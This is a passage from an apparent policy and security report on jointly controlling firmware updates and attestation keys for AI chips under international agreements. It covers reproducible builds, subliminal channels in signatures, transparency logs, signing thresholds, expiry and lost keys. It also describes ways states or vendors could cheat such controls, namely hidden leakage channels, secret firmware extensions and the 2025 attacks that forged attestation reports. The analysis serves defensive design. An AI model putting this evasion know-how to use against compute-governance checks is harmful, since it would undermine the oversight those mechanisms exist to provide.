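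Rivas and colleagues consider blind signing so likely that designers should plan for it, and suggest that an internal service checking transactions against fixed rules might have stopped the Bybit theft. A state could check firmware in the same way. Its own computer would check the version number and whether the update changes the list of approvers, the threshold or the code that counts signatures, since such a change is equivalent to replacing Bybit's wallet program. The HSM would then display the hash it was about to sign, and an officer would compare it with a hash the state's own laboratory calculated.

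### Compiling the source independently

The laboratory needs to calculate that hash from something better than the vendor's file. Engineers write firmware as source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into the file that the chip runs. Reviewers can examine the source, but they also need to know that the vendor's file came from it. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different files, because details such as the time and the machine's settings end up in the file. A reproducible build removes these differences, so the same source always produces the same file.

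Each state can then compile the source on its own computers and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the vendor's file. If the hashes match, the vendor added nothing after the reviewers read the source. If they differ, the state should not sign until the vendor has explained why.

Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues report in *CHAINIAC* (2017) that Debian, a large free operating system, could already build about 21,000 packages this way, or 90% of those in its testing suite. Compiling is usually quick. The Tor Browser took 32 hours on a laptop, but in their own tests with more than a hundred verifiers, the whole process averaged five minutes per package. Reading the source takes far longer, although for a small update reviewers can concentrate on what has changed.

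The vendor would have to hand over the complete source, the exact compiler and its settings, and any outside code in the file. If it encrypts its firmware, it would also have to supply the unencrypted version. For vendors that keep their source secret, Nikitin and colleagues suggest showing it only to independent verifiers who sign non-disclosure agreements. This may satisfy an ordinary customer, but a rival state is unlikely to trust verifiers whom the vendor chose and whose own government could pressure them.

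A possible compromise is a reading room in a neutral country. B's engineers would examine and compile the source on computers that B had supplied, leave with only the hash, and let the vendor destroy the computers afterwards. They would still remember what they had read, including any flaws they found and didn't report. If the vendor can't accept this arrangement, B would have to trust the vendor's word about what it is signing.

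Matching hashes do not rule out a backdoor, because if the vendor supplies a compiler that secretly adds one, every state will produce the same corrupted file. CHAINIAC assumes that enough of the verifiers use a trustworthy compiler. The states could test the vendor's compiler if they also had its source. They would compile that source with two unrelated compilers, then use each of the resulting programs to compile it again. Both final files should be identical to the vendor's compiler. Neither matching hashes nor this test would reveal a backdoor in the firmware's own source, where a deliberate flaw can look like an honest mistake.

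### Hidden messages in signatures

A signature can carry a secret message even when everyone has read and approved the message being signed. Gustavus Simmons, who designed the seismometer scheme described earlier, discovered this through another arms-control problem. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes how, in 1978, the United States was considering letting the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union would accept the reports only if the United States could not forge the signatures on them.

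Under the plan, trucks would have moved 100 missiles and some dummy loads around the silos, according to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018). In each silo, a sealed unit containing a Soviet-built cryptographic module would have reported whether a missile was there. Simmons realised that the module's answers could carry hidden information. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, so even a small hidden message could have given away the missiles' positions.

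The National Security Agency thought the trick would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States eventually dropped the plan because of its cost. The background is somewhat uncertain. A ScienceBlogs reader doubted that the SALT II treaty had limited Minuteman missiles in this way, and the article suggests that Simmons may have been thinking of the MX missile.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the simplest form of such a channel. The sending device secretly has two encryption keys. The host's public key decrypts the result to the same harmless message whichever key the device uses, but the receiver can tell which one it used and so learns one extra bit.

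Many modern signatures have much more room for a hidden message, because the signer picks a random nonce each time. In the earlier Schnorr example, the private key was 5, the challenge was 4 and the final number in the signature, z, was 1. Anyone who knows the private key can recover the nonce by calculating 1 − 4 × 5 = −19, which is 15 modulo 17. The signer might have chosen 15 as a secret message, and nobody without the key could tell.

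*Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (Simmons, 1994) showed that the US Digital Signature Algorithm has the same weakness. Its widest hidden channel works only if the receiver knows the signer's private key, but narrower ones do not require this. For example, a signer could send eight bits by trying about 256 nonces until the signature ended in those bits. *Eliminating Broadband Covert Channels in DSA-Like Signatures* (Fionov and Klevtsov, 2021) puts the capacity of such channels at several bits to about 256 bits per signature.

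For AI chips, attestation is the greater danger. Suppose 10,000 chips from A's vendor sit in B's data centres and send A a signed report every hour, and the vendor has kept copies of the chips' device keys. If each report hid 256 bits, the chips could leak about 7.7 megabytes a day. Leaking a one-terabyte AI model would take more than 350 years at that rate, but the key to an encrypted copy of the model would fit in a single report.

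A state's own HSM could also expose its private key. If the manufacturer can predict the nonce, it can compute the key from a single signature. In the example, someone who knows that the nonce is 15 can work out that 4 times the key equals 1 − 15 modulo 17, so the key is 5.

One remedy is to compute the nonce from the private key and the message, so that each message has only one correct signature. An outsider can't check that the device followed this rule, because checking requires the private key. The owner can check by putting the same key into HSMs from two manufacturers and comparing their signatures. This comparison would work for firmware signing with many algorithms, but not for attestation, because a device's attestation key should never leave its chip.

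For attestation, B could help choose the nonce. Suppose a chip in B's data centre picks 4 and reveals only 8⁴, which is 79 modulo 103. B's equipment then picks 11 and tells the chip to add it, which makes the nonce 15. B multiplies 79 by 8¹¹, which is 23 modulo 103, and gets 66 modulo 103. The first part of the signature must be 66, so B blocks any report with a different number there. The chip can't steer the result because it committed to 4 before it saw the 11. B never learns the full nonce, so it can't calculate the device key. The chip could still leak a little information by refusing to sign certain results, so B should count the refusals.

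In *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, Desmedt proposed signatures that provably contain no hidden messages, with treaty verification as one use. Threshold signing alone does not prevent hidden messages. The last signer to publish its nonce values could try many until the combined signature contained the bits it wanted, unless all signers had to commit to their values before anyone published.

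### Publishing every release

Reviewing source code and collecting signatures take time. The alternative is to let the vendor sign alone, but the chip would reject any firmware that the vendor had not first entered in a public log. A government could still order the vendor to sign a malicious version, but the vendor could not do so secretly.

Such a log only grows, and anyone can detect an attempt to change or delete an old entry. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash represents the whole list. To prove that a release is one of a million entries, the operator supplies 20 hashes. The chip combines them with the release's own hash and checks that the result matches the final hash, which the operator has signed. Valsorda (2025) explains in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that a client can do this without contacting the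 log. The vendor could therefore attach the proof to the firmware, and the chip could check it during startup.

A dishonest operator might keep two logs, one for the public and one for the chips it wants to attack. Independent witnesses can prevent this by co-signing a log's final hash only if that log extends the one they saw before. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes a protocol for such witnessing, called CoSi. A thief with the vendor's key would also need enough witnesses' keys, or would have to show the forged release to honest witnesses. In tests, 8,000 witnesses co-signed a statement in about two seconds, and their combined signature was about 100 bytes long.

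CHAINIAC builds on CoSi to protect software updates. A minimum number of developers must sign each release, some witnesses compile the source code to check that it produces the released program, and users' computers accept only releases that enough witnesses have approved and logged. With ten witnesses, seven would have to sign, and the system could tolerate three dishonest ones. Two conflicting logs would need seven signatures each, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both, and at least one of those four would be honest and refuse.

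These checks delay any release that is slow to compile. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) avoids this delay by having monitors compile the software after its release. This gets an urgent release out sooner, but chips may already be running the firmware by the time a monitor finds a mismatch.

Ordinary software already uses public logs every day. Google logs the hash of every Go programming language module version that passes through its download service, and the Go download command checks the proof for each module. Sigsum, a free system for logging signatures, uses witnesses as well. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes how Sigsum's verifiers reject any signature that the signer has not publicly logged, while monitors can raise an alert. Sigsum now offers a ready-made policy that relies on production logs and witnesses. A treaty chip would need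 the same check for logging in its permanent code, alongside any program that counts signatures.

The argument for publication over joint signing is that witnesses can co-sign automatically within seconds, without having to agree that an update is a good idea. Publication should also deter attackers who depend on secrecy. FOSDEM's *Sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency* (2025), a talk at an open-source software conference, assumes an attacker who controls the signing key, the distribution system, the log server and some of the witnesses, and still aims to detect the attack. Nikitin and colleagues add that publicity can protect developers, because there is less point in coercing them to sign something that everyone will see.

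Logging protects B's own chips fairly well. If A has the vendor sign a special version for B's data centres, it will appear in the log, and B's operators can examine it before they install it. They need the firmware itself to do this, and ideally the source code, because a Sigsum entry contains only a hash, the signature and a reference to the signer's key. An agreement should therefore require the vendor to deposit every logged file with the other states. Somebody also has to check the log, since Valsorda warns that logs are "useless without monitoring".

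Publication does much less to stop A from cheating on its own chips. A could log firmware that undercounts operations and start running it a minute later. B would know that a new version existed but might need months to find the undercounting. Under joint signing, other states would have had to approve the firmware before A's chips could run it. A log also would not stop a government that no longer cared about being caught, as might well happen in a crisis.

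A waiting period would help somewhat. In CHAINIAC, witnesses sign a statement of the current time and latest release at least once an hour. A chip could require one such statement that includes the new firmware and another from at least seven days later, so that rivals always had a week to examine a release and object. The chip would not need its own clock. But urgent repairs would also have to wait a week, which gives up much of the speed that made publication attractive.

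The states can combine publication with a quorum. A chip could require three approvals out of five as well as proof that the firmware is in the log. If three states conspired, or a thief stole three keys, the other two states would at least see what had been signed. A state could witness every release immediately, even if it needed weeks to decide whether to approve it. But any four of the ten witnesses in the earlier example could stop new entries by refusing to sign. It would be sensible to include universities and neutral countries among the witnesses, so that no group of rivals has four.

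## Vetoes, expiry dates and lost keys

If an update needs several signatures, some of the signers can stop it by withholding theirs. When Adi Shamir introduced secret sharing in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), he wrote that mutually suspicious people would ideally act by consent, but that giving each of them a veto can paralyse the group.

FlexHEG gives every approver such a veto over firmware updates. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, an update expires after, say, three months, and a chip that has not installed a newer one by then locks itself. The extension rule mentioned earlier, which might require a majority of the approvers, keeps a disagreement from locking every chip.

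### Who can block an update

Under a k-of-n rule, blocking an update takes n − k + 1 votes, because if only n − k votes are against it, the other k can still pass it. Aarne and Petrie say that a major state needs n − k votes to block new rules by itself, which is one too few.

The missing vote would matter if states bargained over voting weights. Suppose three major powers have three votes each and four smaller states have one each, making 13. A threshold of 11 gives each major power a veto, because 13 − 11 + 1 = 3 votes are enough to block an update. Any three of the smaller states could then also block one together. Withholding two votes would leave 11, enough for the update to pass, although the n − k formula implies that two votes can block it.

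Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. Without one, other states could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one state, perhaps to make that state share its technology. They see one advantage in supermajority voting: it could restrain a state that was becoming too powerful. States might accept this if they were unsure which of them it would be used against, but today's AI leaders know who they are, so they would probably refuse.

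### Why updates expire

Voluntary updates are good enough for a verification-only agreement, because each chip's attestation shows which version it runs. They don't work for enforced rules, because an operator who disliked a new rule could decline to install the update. The approvers also can't rely on a signal to switch off outdated chips. As *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out, a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block the signal. Permission therefore has to lapse unless someone renews it.

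Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about a month for the first firmware versions, so that operators install repairs quickly, and longer ones once the firmware is stable. The chip needs a way to measure time. Petrie and Aarne mention a secure clock or a counter of the chip's operating cycles, but an operator could cheat the counter by leaving chips idle and secretly saving their remaining cycles for later.

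States could instead attest to which firmware version they are running and threaten to retaliate against anyone who fell behind. Rollback protection would stop a state from proving that it had installed the new rules and then returning to the old ones. But a state could still delay its own update until its rivals had installed theirs and could not go back, and it would then be the only one able to break the new rules. If the old version has an expiry date, this advantage lasts only until then.

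### Hostages and secret extensions

Expiry makes a refusal much more powerful. Without the extension rule, one approver could lock every chip within three months by refusing to sign anything new. That approver could demand almost anything in return for its signature, especially if it had secretly found a way to free its own chips from the mechanism.

Extensions reduce this threat but create another. Suppose one signature is enough to extend an update. State A joins the others in signing stricter rules, then secretly signs an extension of the old rules for some of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer update exists.

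If an extension needs signatures from e of the n approvers, n − e + 1 of them can block it for everyone by refusing to sign. Every approver has already signed the new update, so any state that also extends the old one is signing twice. A secret extension therefore takes e dishonest states. The table shows both numbers for five approvers.

| Signatures needed to extend | Refusals needed to lock all chips | Double-signers needed for a secret extension |
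|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

The last two columns always add up to n + 1, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier. Requiring three signatures looks like the best choice for five approvers. With three approvers, a majority is two, and Aarne and Petrie note that two states could then make demands of the third. They add that some people might welcome such leverage if it led to stricter safety rules or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

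When an update needs signatures from only k of n signers, approving two conflicting updates takes 2k signatures, so at least 2k − n signers must have signed both. One double-signer is enough under a 2-of-3 rule, while a 5-of-7 rule requires three. A 2-of-4 rule gives no protection, because two separate pairs could approve conflicting updates without anyone signing twice.

Aarne and Petrie propose two further defences against secret extensions. The first is for chips to attest to their firmware version, with rollback protection to keep them on it, though a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and run them in a secret data centre. The second is for each approver to keep its private key inside a guarantee processor, which would put a serial number or time on everything it signed and refuse to sign two updates with conflicting lifetimes. Even a device that only numbered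 its signatures would help, because the others would ask to see number 13 if A's public signatures went from 12 to 14.

The details are still an open research question. The other states would have to trust a device that A holds and the firmware it runs. Backups are also a problem, since a second device with the same key would keep its own count and could sign a conflicting extension. A public log of the kind described earlier seems simpler. If chips rejected any extension that was not in the log, A could still sign one but could not keep it secret unless enough of the log's witnesses helped.

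### A baseline that nobody can revoke

A chip whose firmware expires could fall back on a baseline ruleset instead of stopping completely. Aarne and Petrie compare this permanent set of permissions to a bill of rights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests two kinds of permission. A chip could do any work as part of a cluster too small to be dangerous, provided the cluster's outside connection was too slow for it to be used as part of a larger one. It could also run specific workloads that authorities had signed as safe, such as an approved model with its safeguards in place. Most chips that serve existing models might then need no licence.

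Slowing the chip down is another option. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes hardware that limits performance by degrees. It argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic, because not every threat requires one and it would disrupt other work on the same system.

A baseline would make hostage-taking less effective, because refusing a signature would no longer shut down the AI systems that hospitals and businesses already use. Aarne and Petrie think it might even make extensions unnecessary and states more willing to accept majority voting. But they expect that major states would still find it unacceptable to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

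The baseline has to be permanent. Petrie and Aarne point out that nobody can repair a flaw in it without the users' cooperation, and any operator could reach the flaw by letting the newer firmware expire. The baseline's limits are also hard to choose. Generous limits leave little for the agreement to govern, while very strict ones make the chip hardly more useful than a locked one. Better algorithms could make a cluster dangerous even if it was harmless when the states chose the limit, and an approved model could turn out to be dangerous years later. Any state that could approve workloads by itself could exempt itself from the rules.

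Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline very challenging for the first versions of FlexHEG, so an early agreement would probably have to rely on extensions. They also discuss a ratchet, under which the rules start strict and can only become looser. This could be as simple as making updates optional, because operators would install only those that gave them more freedom. However, operators would also decline any repair that closed a loophole.

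### Losing a key

Sometimes a signature is missing because the signer has lost the key. In 2025, a lost key share prevented the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the main academic conferences on cryptography, from decrypting the result of its own election. Members had voted for directors and officers from 17 October to 16 November using Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three had to take part so that no two could collude. One trustee permanently lost their part. The association's statement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

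Nobody could recover the result, so the IACR held the election again from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025). According to heise online's *WTF*, the association had considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. The software had also left it little choice, because the version of Helios it used had no k-of-n option (Security Cryptography Whatever, *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard*, 2025). For the second election, the association announced a 2-of-3 rule and, as DIGIT reported, a written procedure for the trustees. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) had warned that trustees in such elections rarely understand their responsibilities clearly.

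If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing their part, independently of the others, a 3-of-3 key fails with probability 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. A 2-of-3 key fails only if at least two parts are lost, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. But stealing two parts is now enough to use the key, and two trustees can collude, as readers of the Schneier on Security post pointed out. One of them recommended 3-of-5 instead.

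| Rule | Losses that make the key unusable | Chance of this if each part has a 1% chance of loss | Thefts that let someone use the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3% | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.03% | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.001% | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 4.9% | 5 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 0.003% | 5 |

Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1, which gives 2 of 3, 3 of 5 and so on. The key then survives the loss of k − 1 parts, and it stays secret even if a thief gets k − 1 of the others. The key is less safe against loss than this suggests if the parts are likely to be lost together, for instance because several trustees use the same faulty HSM.

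The same arithmetic applies when each state signs with its own key. FlexHEG requires every approver to sign an update, so with five approvers and a 1% risk of losing each key, there is almost a 5% chance that nobody can ever change the rules again. The chips could keep running on extensions, but nobody could repair their firmware. Each state can cut its own risk to 0.03%, without asking the others, by splitting its key among three of its agencies under a 2-of-3 rule. If all five states do this, their combined risk falls to about 0.15%.

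The agreement also needs a way to replace a lost key. If every approver must sign every update, the update that replaces a lost key must be signed with the lost key itself. States could avoid this by registering a spare key at the start and storing it somewhere else. Alternatively, the others could replace a key after several months' public notice, unless someone signed an objection with the old key. This would let a state block an attempt to expel it, but a thief who had the key could also block its replacement.

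Licensing keys need even more protection against loss. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip with thousands of small circuits, each of which stops an essential function unless the circuit has recently received a licence. Destroying every copy of the licensing keys would permanently disable the chips, and a thief with the keys could license chips without limit. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places to guard against destruction, requiring a quorum to guard against theft, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Licences should also last for days rather than hours, to leave time to restore communications if someone cuts them.

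### When a state leaves

With separate signatures, removing a state means removing its key from the list in every chip. If all the approvers must sign, the departing state has to sign its own removal, whereas under a 4-of-5 rule the other four could remove it. But if the list is fixed in the chips, the remaining four would all have to sign every update, and a second departure would end updates.

The extension rule determines whether a departing state can keep using its own chips. If one signature is enough, the state can keep extending the old firmware and run its chips under the old rules for as long as they last. If an extension takes three signatures, the remaining states can let those chips expire. A state therefore loses much more by leaving when the threshold is higher. Some states would see this as the purpose of the agreement, while others would see it as a reason not to join.

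Members can instead pass a shared key to a new group without rebuilding it. *Pivot* (2026), which uses this method for a different kind of cryptographic protocol, calls it committee resharing. In the earlier example, the key was 5 and parties 1, 2 and 3 held the shares 8, 11 and 14, modulo 17. Suppose party 3 leaves and party 4 joins. Parties 1 and 2 multiply their shares by their weights, 2 and −1, to get 16 and 6, which add up to 5 modulo 17. Each then draws a new line that starts at its own number, such as 16 + 2x and 6 + 5x, and sends every member of the new group the line's height at that member's position. Each member adds up the heights it receives, so parties 1, 2 and 4 now hold 12, 2 and 16, which lie on the line 5 + 7x. The key is still 5 and the public key is unchanged, so the chips don't need updating.

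A dishonest member could ruin the key during this process. If party 2 started its line at 7 instead of 6, the new shares would fit together but would belong to the key 6, which no chip accepts. *Pivot* therefore requires each old member to prove that its line starts at the right number. Shoup (2025) describes a simple scheme that can be used for occasional resharing among up to about 13 parties, which would suit a group of states.

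Old shares can still rebuild the key after the members have made new ones. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) states that old shares become useless after a refresh, so a thief would have to compromise a full quorum within one period. But this is true only if enough members delete their old shares. Shamir had already noted that a departing member's piece is gone only when that person makes it inaccessible even to themselves. If a state left a 2-of-3 group and both it and an ally still in the group had kept their old shares, the two could sign firmware in the group's name, and chips could not distinguish their signatures from legitimate ones.

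The only complete remedy is to give the chips a new public key. Petrie would build the keys into the chip's circuits so that nobody could alter them. The states would then have to replace the chips to change the keys. Ansari quotes an estimate that new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips take even longer to displace older ones. Petrie also suggests using different keys for each batch, which would at least keep a departed state's key out of later chips.

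Two states could avoid shared control by using what *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls binding commitments. Each state locks its own chips into an agreed ruleset for a fixed time and cannot undo this early. The chips prove to the other state that the commitment exists. Both states promise to renew well before the end. If a one-year commitment is due for renewal after six months and one state does not renew, the other has six months' warning before the commitment expires. Neither state can shut down the other's chips, but they also cannot tighten each other's rules.

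### Urgent repairs

How much joint approval delays a repair depends on the kind of flaw. If a flaw lets outsiders attack a chip, its owner will want the repair at once, and the approvers cause the delay. If a flaw lets the owner evade the rules, the owner would rather keep it. Petrie and Aarne note that an operator with a three-month licence can ignore an update for three months, so here the expiry date may cause more delay than the approvers. Shorter licences would help but mean more work for operators. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering them through data diodes, one-way links that carry data into an isolated data centre but not out.

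An agreement could let a smaller quorum, say three of five states, approve emergency repairs that expire after two weeks unless all five confirm them. The rollback counter should not advance until then, so that the chips can still return to the previous version. But a chip has no means of checking whether an update repairs a flaw or changes the rules, so three allied states could use the emergency procedure to restrict the other two, or to lift the restrictions on their own chips for two weeks. And if any one state refused to confirm a genuine repair, the chips would have to return to the flawed version.

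It would be safer to require everyone's approval for less of the firmware. If a separate guarantee processor enforces the rules, the states could require everyone's signature on that processor's firmware and let the vendor repair the rest of the chip's firmware on its own. This works only if the processor can take its measurements without relying on the vendor's firmware. Repairs to the processor's own firmware would still need everyone's consent, but a small program should need fewer of them.

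Extensions are easier to prepare ahead of time because they contain no new code. Approvers could sign a few in advance, much as the operator of the DNS root key prepared to do in the pandemic, in case a war or closed border stopped them from communicating. They would have to guard these carefully, since a state with a stored extension could secretly keep using old rules.

### A veto over AI computing

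Aarne and Petrie also consider the opposite view, that each approver should be able to stop the whole industry. Advanced AI could affect everyone and might threaten humanity's survival, so it may be reasonable to require the consent of all the major powers before anyone develops it further. If they could not agree, development would stop by default. Aarne and Petrie think this would be most feasible if the chips used for research were separate from those that run existing systems. The veto would then apply only to research chips, and the others would keep running under a baseline that prevented their use for research.

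The argument is strongest for large training runs, where a pause of a few months would be tolerable if the danger were real. It is much weaker for repairs and everyday use, where a pause does harm and makes nobody safer. A state could also use its veto for reasons unrelated to safety. One that was behind in AI could block its rivals' research until it caught up, or demand trade concessions in return for its consent.

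According to Ansari, the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political rather than technical, because many states would refuse to give any single authority that much leverage. Some proposals would divide the authority among several jurisdictions, but nobody has worked them out in detail. A universal veto would give every approver the same leverage. The veto would affect only chips that contain the mechanism, so a state with a large stock of older chips could refuse to sign and continue its own research.

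## Which attestation keys can be split

People sign firmware a few times a year, so several states can each examine a file before approving it. Attestation happens too often for such review. If three million AI chips each send a signed report every hour, they produce 72 million signatures a day, and each report has to come from the chip it describes. The device key must therefore be inside the chip, ready for use. The guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne describe would need its own internal signing key for the same reason.

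Cryptographers could split a device key into shares and give some of the shares to states, but this would achieve little. If the states could sign without the chip, a signature would no longer show that the chip had made the report. If they could sign only with the chip, they would be approving measurements they could not check. States that want more than one signature on a report would do better to put several whole keys in the same machine, as Simmons did with his chain of boxes.

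States can divide the authority to decide which device keys are valid. This includes the certifying key, which vouches for new chips, the list of revoked chips, and the list of approved firmware hashes. The firmware list is the easiest to share. Intel's *Platform Security Services Overview* (2023) describes a standard format for it, the reference integrity manifest, which records the hash of every file in a software package. States that approve a firmware release could sign its manifest at the same time, so verifiers would no longer have to take the hashes from the vendor.

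Sharing these powers also doesn't require a new chip. Permanent code in the chip checks firmware signatures, but certificates are checked only by the verifier, which is ordinary software. A Caliptra chip, for example, never checks the vendor's certificate for its own identity key. States could therefore jointly certify existing chips if they could reliably collect the chips' public keys.

### Who could copy a device key

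A certificate gives little assurance if someone outside the chip has a copy of the device key. Caliptra derives its device key from a seed, a random number stored in the chip's fuses. CHIPS Alliance lets manufacturers produce the seed in three ways, which expose it to different people.

| Source of the seed | Who could copy the device key |
|---|---|
| The chip's own random number generator | Anyone who can predict the generator's output or read the seed from the chip |
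| An HSM or other equipment at the factory | Whoever controls that equipment, without ever touching the chip |
| Both sources combined | Anyone who knows the factory's value and can predict the generator, or who can read the finished seed |

The fuses hold a scrambled seed that only the chip's hardware is supposed to be able to unscramble. CHIPS Alliance still tells vendors to consider whether their factory equipment could leak a seed or put the same one into several chips.

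For rival states, a seed made inside the chip is better than one made by the factory. But B can't tell from a finished chip which method the factory used, because a copied key makes the same signatures as the original.

### How Intel, AMD and Nvidia certify keys

Intel, AMD and Nvidia each control their own certifying keys. At Intel and AMD, the keys mainly support confidential computing, which hides a program or a whole virtual machine from whoever runs the server. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), a proposal from the Japanese company Acompany, says that the vendor knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it. If that is right, the vendor can imitate its own chips without issuing false certificates.

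Intel certifies a key for each server, called the provisioning certification key, which is used to certify the key that signs reports. The certificate also contains a number unique to the processor. If a server has several processors, Intel's registration service must also check that the server's description of itself comes from genuine hardware, according to *Intel® SGX and Intel® TDX services*, a copy of older Intel documentation on git.hoyer.xyz.

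An AMD processor derives its key from a secret seed and its firmware version (Shen and Qin, 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*). Updating the firmware changes the key, so a report signed with the new key should prove that the chip has been updated. AMD also offers cloud companies a different kind of key, derived from a seed that AMD keeps on its servers for each company. The company requests the key for a particular chip and installs it there. This key shows customers whose machine they are using, but because AMD keeps the seed, it can make the key again.

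Outsiders cannot confirm that the factory kept no copy of the identity key it burned into the fuses of an Nvidia H100. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that nothing in the design of attestation systems stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid attestations for a fake machine.

### Signing a million keys at once

Suppose a factory makes three million AI chips and five states want to certify them jointly. If their representatives approved one chip a minute, day and night, approving them all would take about 5.7 years, so the states would have to sign in batches.

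The factory would send every state the public keys of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) chips. Each state would use a hash tree, the same structure used for a public log, to reduce the list to one final hash. If all five states got the same hash, each would sign it with its own key.

Each chip would then carry a proof that its public key was on the list. As with a log of a million entries, the proof would consist of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Three batches would cover all three million chips. With the ML-DSA-87 signatures discussed earlier, the states' signatures would total about 69 kilobytes, compared with about 69 gigabytes if the states signed every chip's certificate separately.

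With batches of a million, the states could not sign for the first chips until the factory had made the last. If the factory spread production over a year, the states could instead sign a batch of about 58,000 chips each week. The proof would shrink to 16 hashes, or 512 bytes, and each state would sign 52 times a year.

Requiring all five signatures to certify new chips is less risky than requiring them for firmware repairs, because a refusal would leave existing chips certified. A state could still use its veto to delay a rival's new data centre. But if three signatures were enough, three allied states could certify chips that did not exist.

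The states also have to decide what to certify. Sakurai's system lets any organisation certify chips by signing their unique identification numbers rather than their keys, which change whenever the firmware does. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel's technologies. Signing numbers is convenient for a company that trusts the vendor, but among rivals, the vendor could attach a new key to an approved number. The states should instead certify a permanent identity key, such as Caliptra's, and use it to certify the keys that change. For AMD's processors, they would have to collect and sign new batches of keys after each firmware update.

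### Matching certificates to chips

If the factory makes 1,000,000 chips and the states certify 1,000,200 keys, the extra 200 certificates could go to programs that imitate chips. Inspectors therefore need to count the chips as they leave the production line, and the states need to check that the list has the same number of keys, with no duplicates.

Chips that fail after certification would make the count inaccurate. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. The states should revoke each device's certificate at the same time, or software could keep using its key after the chip is destroyed.

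Even if the number of keys matches the number of chips, some keys may not have come from the chips. Someone at a factory in A could leave a real chip's key off the list and substitute one generated by a program. A would then have a program that can send reassuring reports and a real chip from which nobody expects reports.

Inspectors could catch this by sending a nonce to each finished chip and checking that it signs with a key on the list. They should test every chip if they can, because with 200 substitutions in a batch, a sample of one chip in a thousand would have only about an 18% chance of including an affected chip. Aarne and Petrie already want someone other than the manufacturer to test every guarantee processor automatically, and a signature check would add little work to that testing.

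Testing a chip with nonces can't reveal whether its key was copied. If the factory made the key on its own equipment, kept a copy and put the original into the chip, the chip would still answer every nonce correctly. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026) has the same problem. It proposes a way for people to sign documents without a certificate authority, but its proof that a key originated in genuine hardware still depends on the manufacturer's attestation root. Signatures from five states can't prove a key's origin either, because the states see only the public keys that come out of the factory.

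A feature of Caliptra could narrow the gap. A chip's owner can burn extra randomness into two 16-byte slots, and the chip mixes it with the seed to derive a second identity key. This protects a buyer if someone copied the seed before delivery. Two rival states could adapt the feature by each filling one slot with its own equipment and then certifying the second key. A vendor that had kept the seed could not compute this key without both states' contributions.

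The inspectors would have to read the new public key directly from the chip, since CHIPS Alliance warns that someone with the seed could register a false key remotely. They would also have to trust that the chip doesn't leak what they had put into it. The slots can't be refilled, so the states couldn't give a chip a new key later.

### The 2025 attacks on attestation keys

In autumn 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract its Intel SGX attestation key. Their attack, WireTap, used equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The machine had "fully trusted status" at the time, according to the researchers' statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025). Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also threatened SGX attestation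 keys and affected AMD's SEV-SNP.

Both attacks affected an older generation of Intel servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended WireTap to current ones in *TEE.fail*. They extracted the Intel-certified key from a fully updated machine, which let them forge SGX and TDX reports at will. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for a similar setup. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a program's signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

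They found a way around Nvidia's attestation without taking a device key from an Nvidia chip. With their forged Intel reports, they could present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. They then ran AI programs with no protection while passing Nvidia's check. Splitting Nvidia's certifying key would not have stopped them, because the Nvidia attestation was genuine.

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to protect against physical attacks of this kind. Intel (2025) did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, but noted that a memory setting on newer processors gives extra protection against Battering RAM. AMD planned no fixes for Battering RAM, for reasons given in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), and took the same position on TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus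 Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it could not repair the underlying weakness in current processors with an update.

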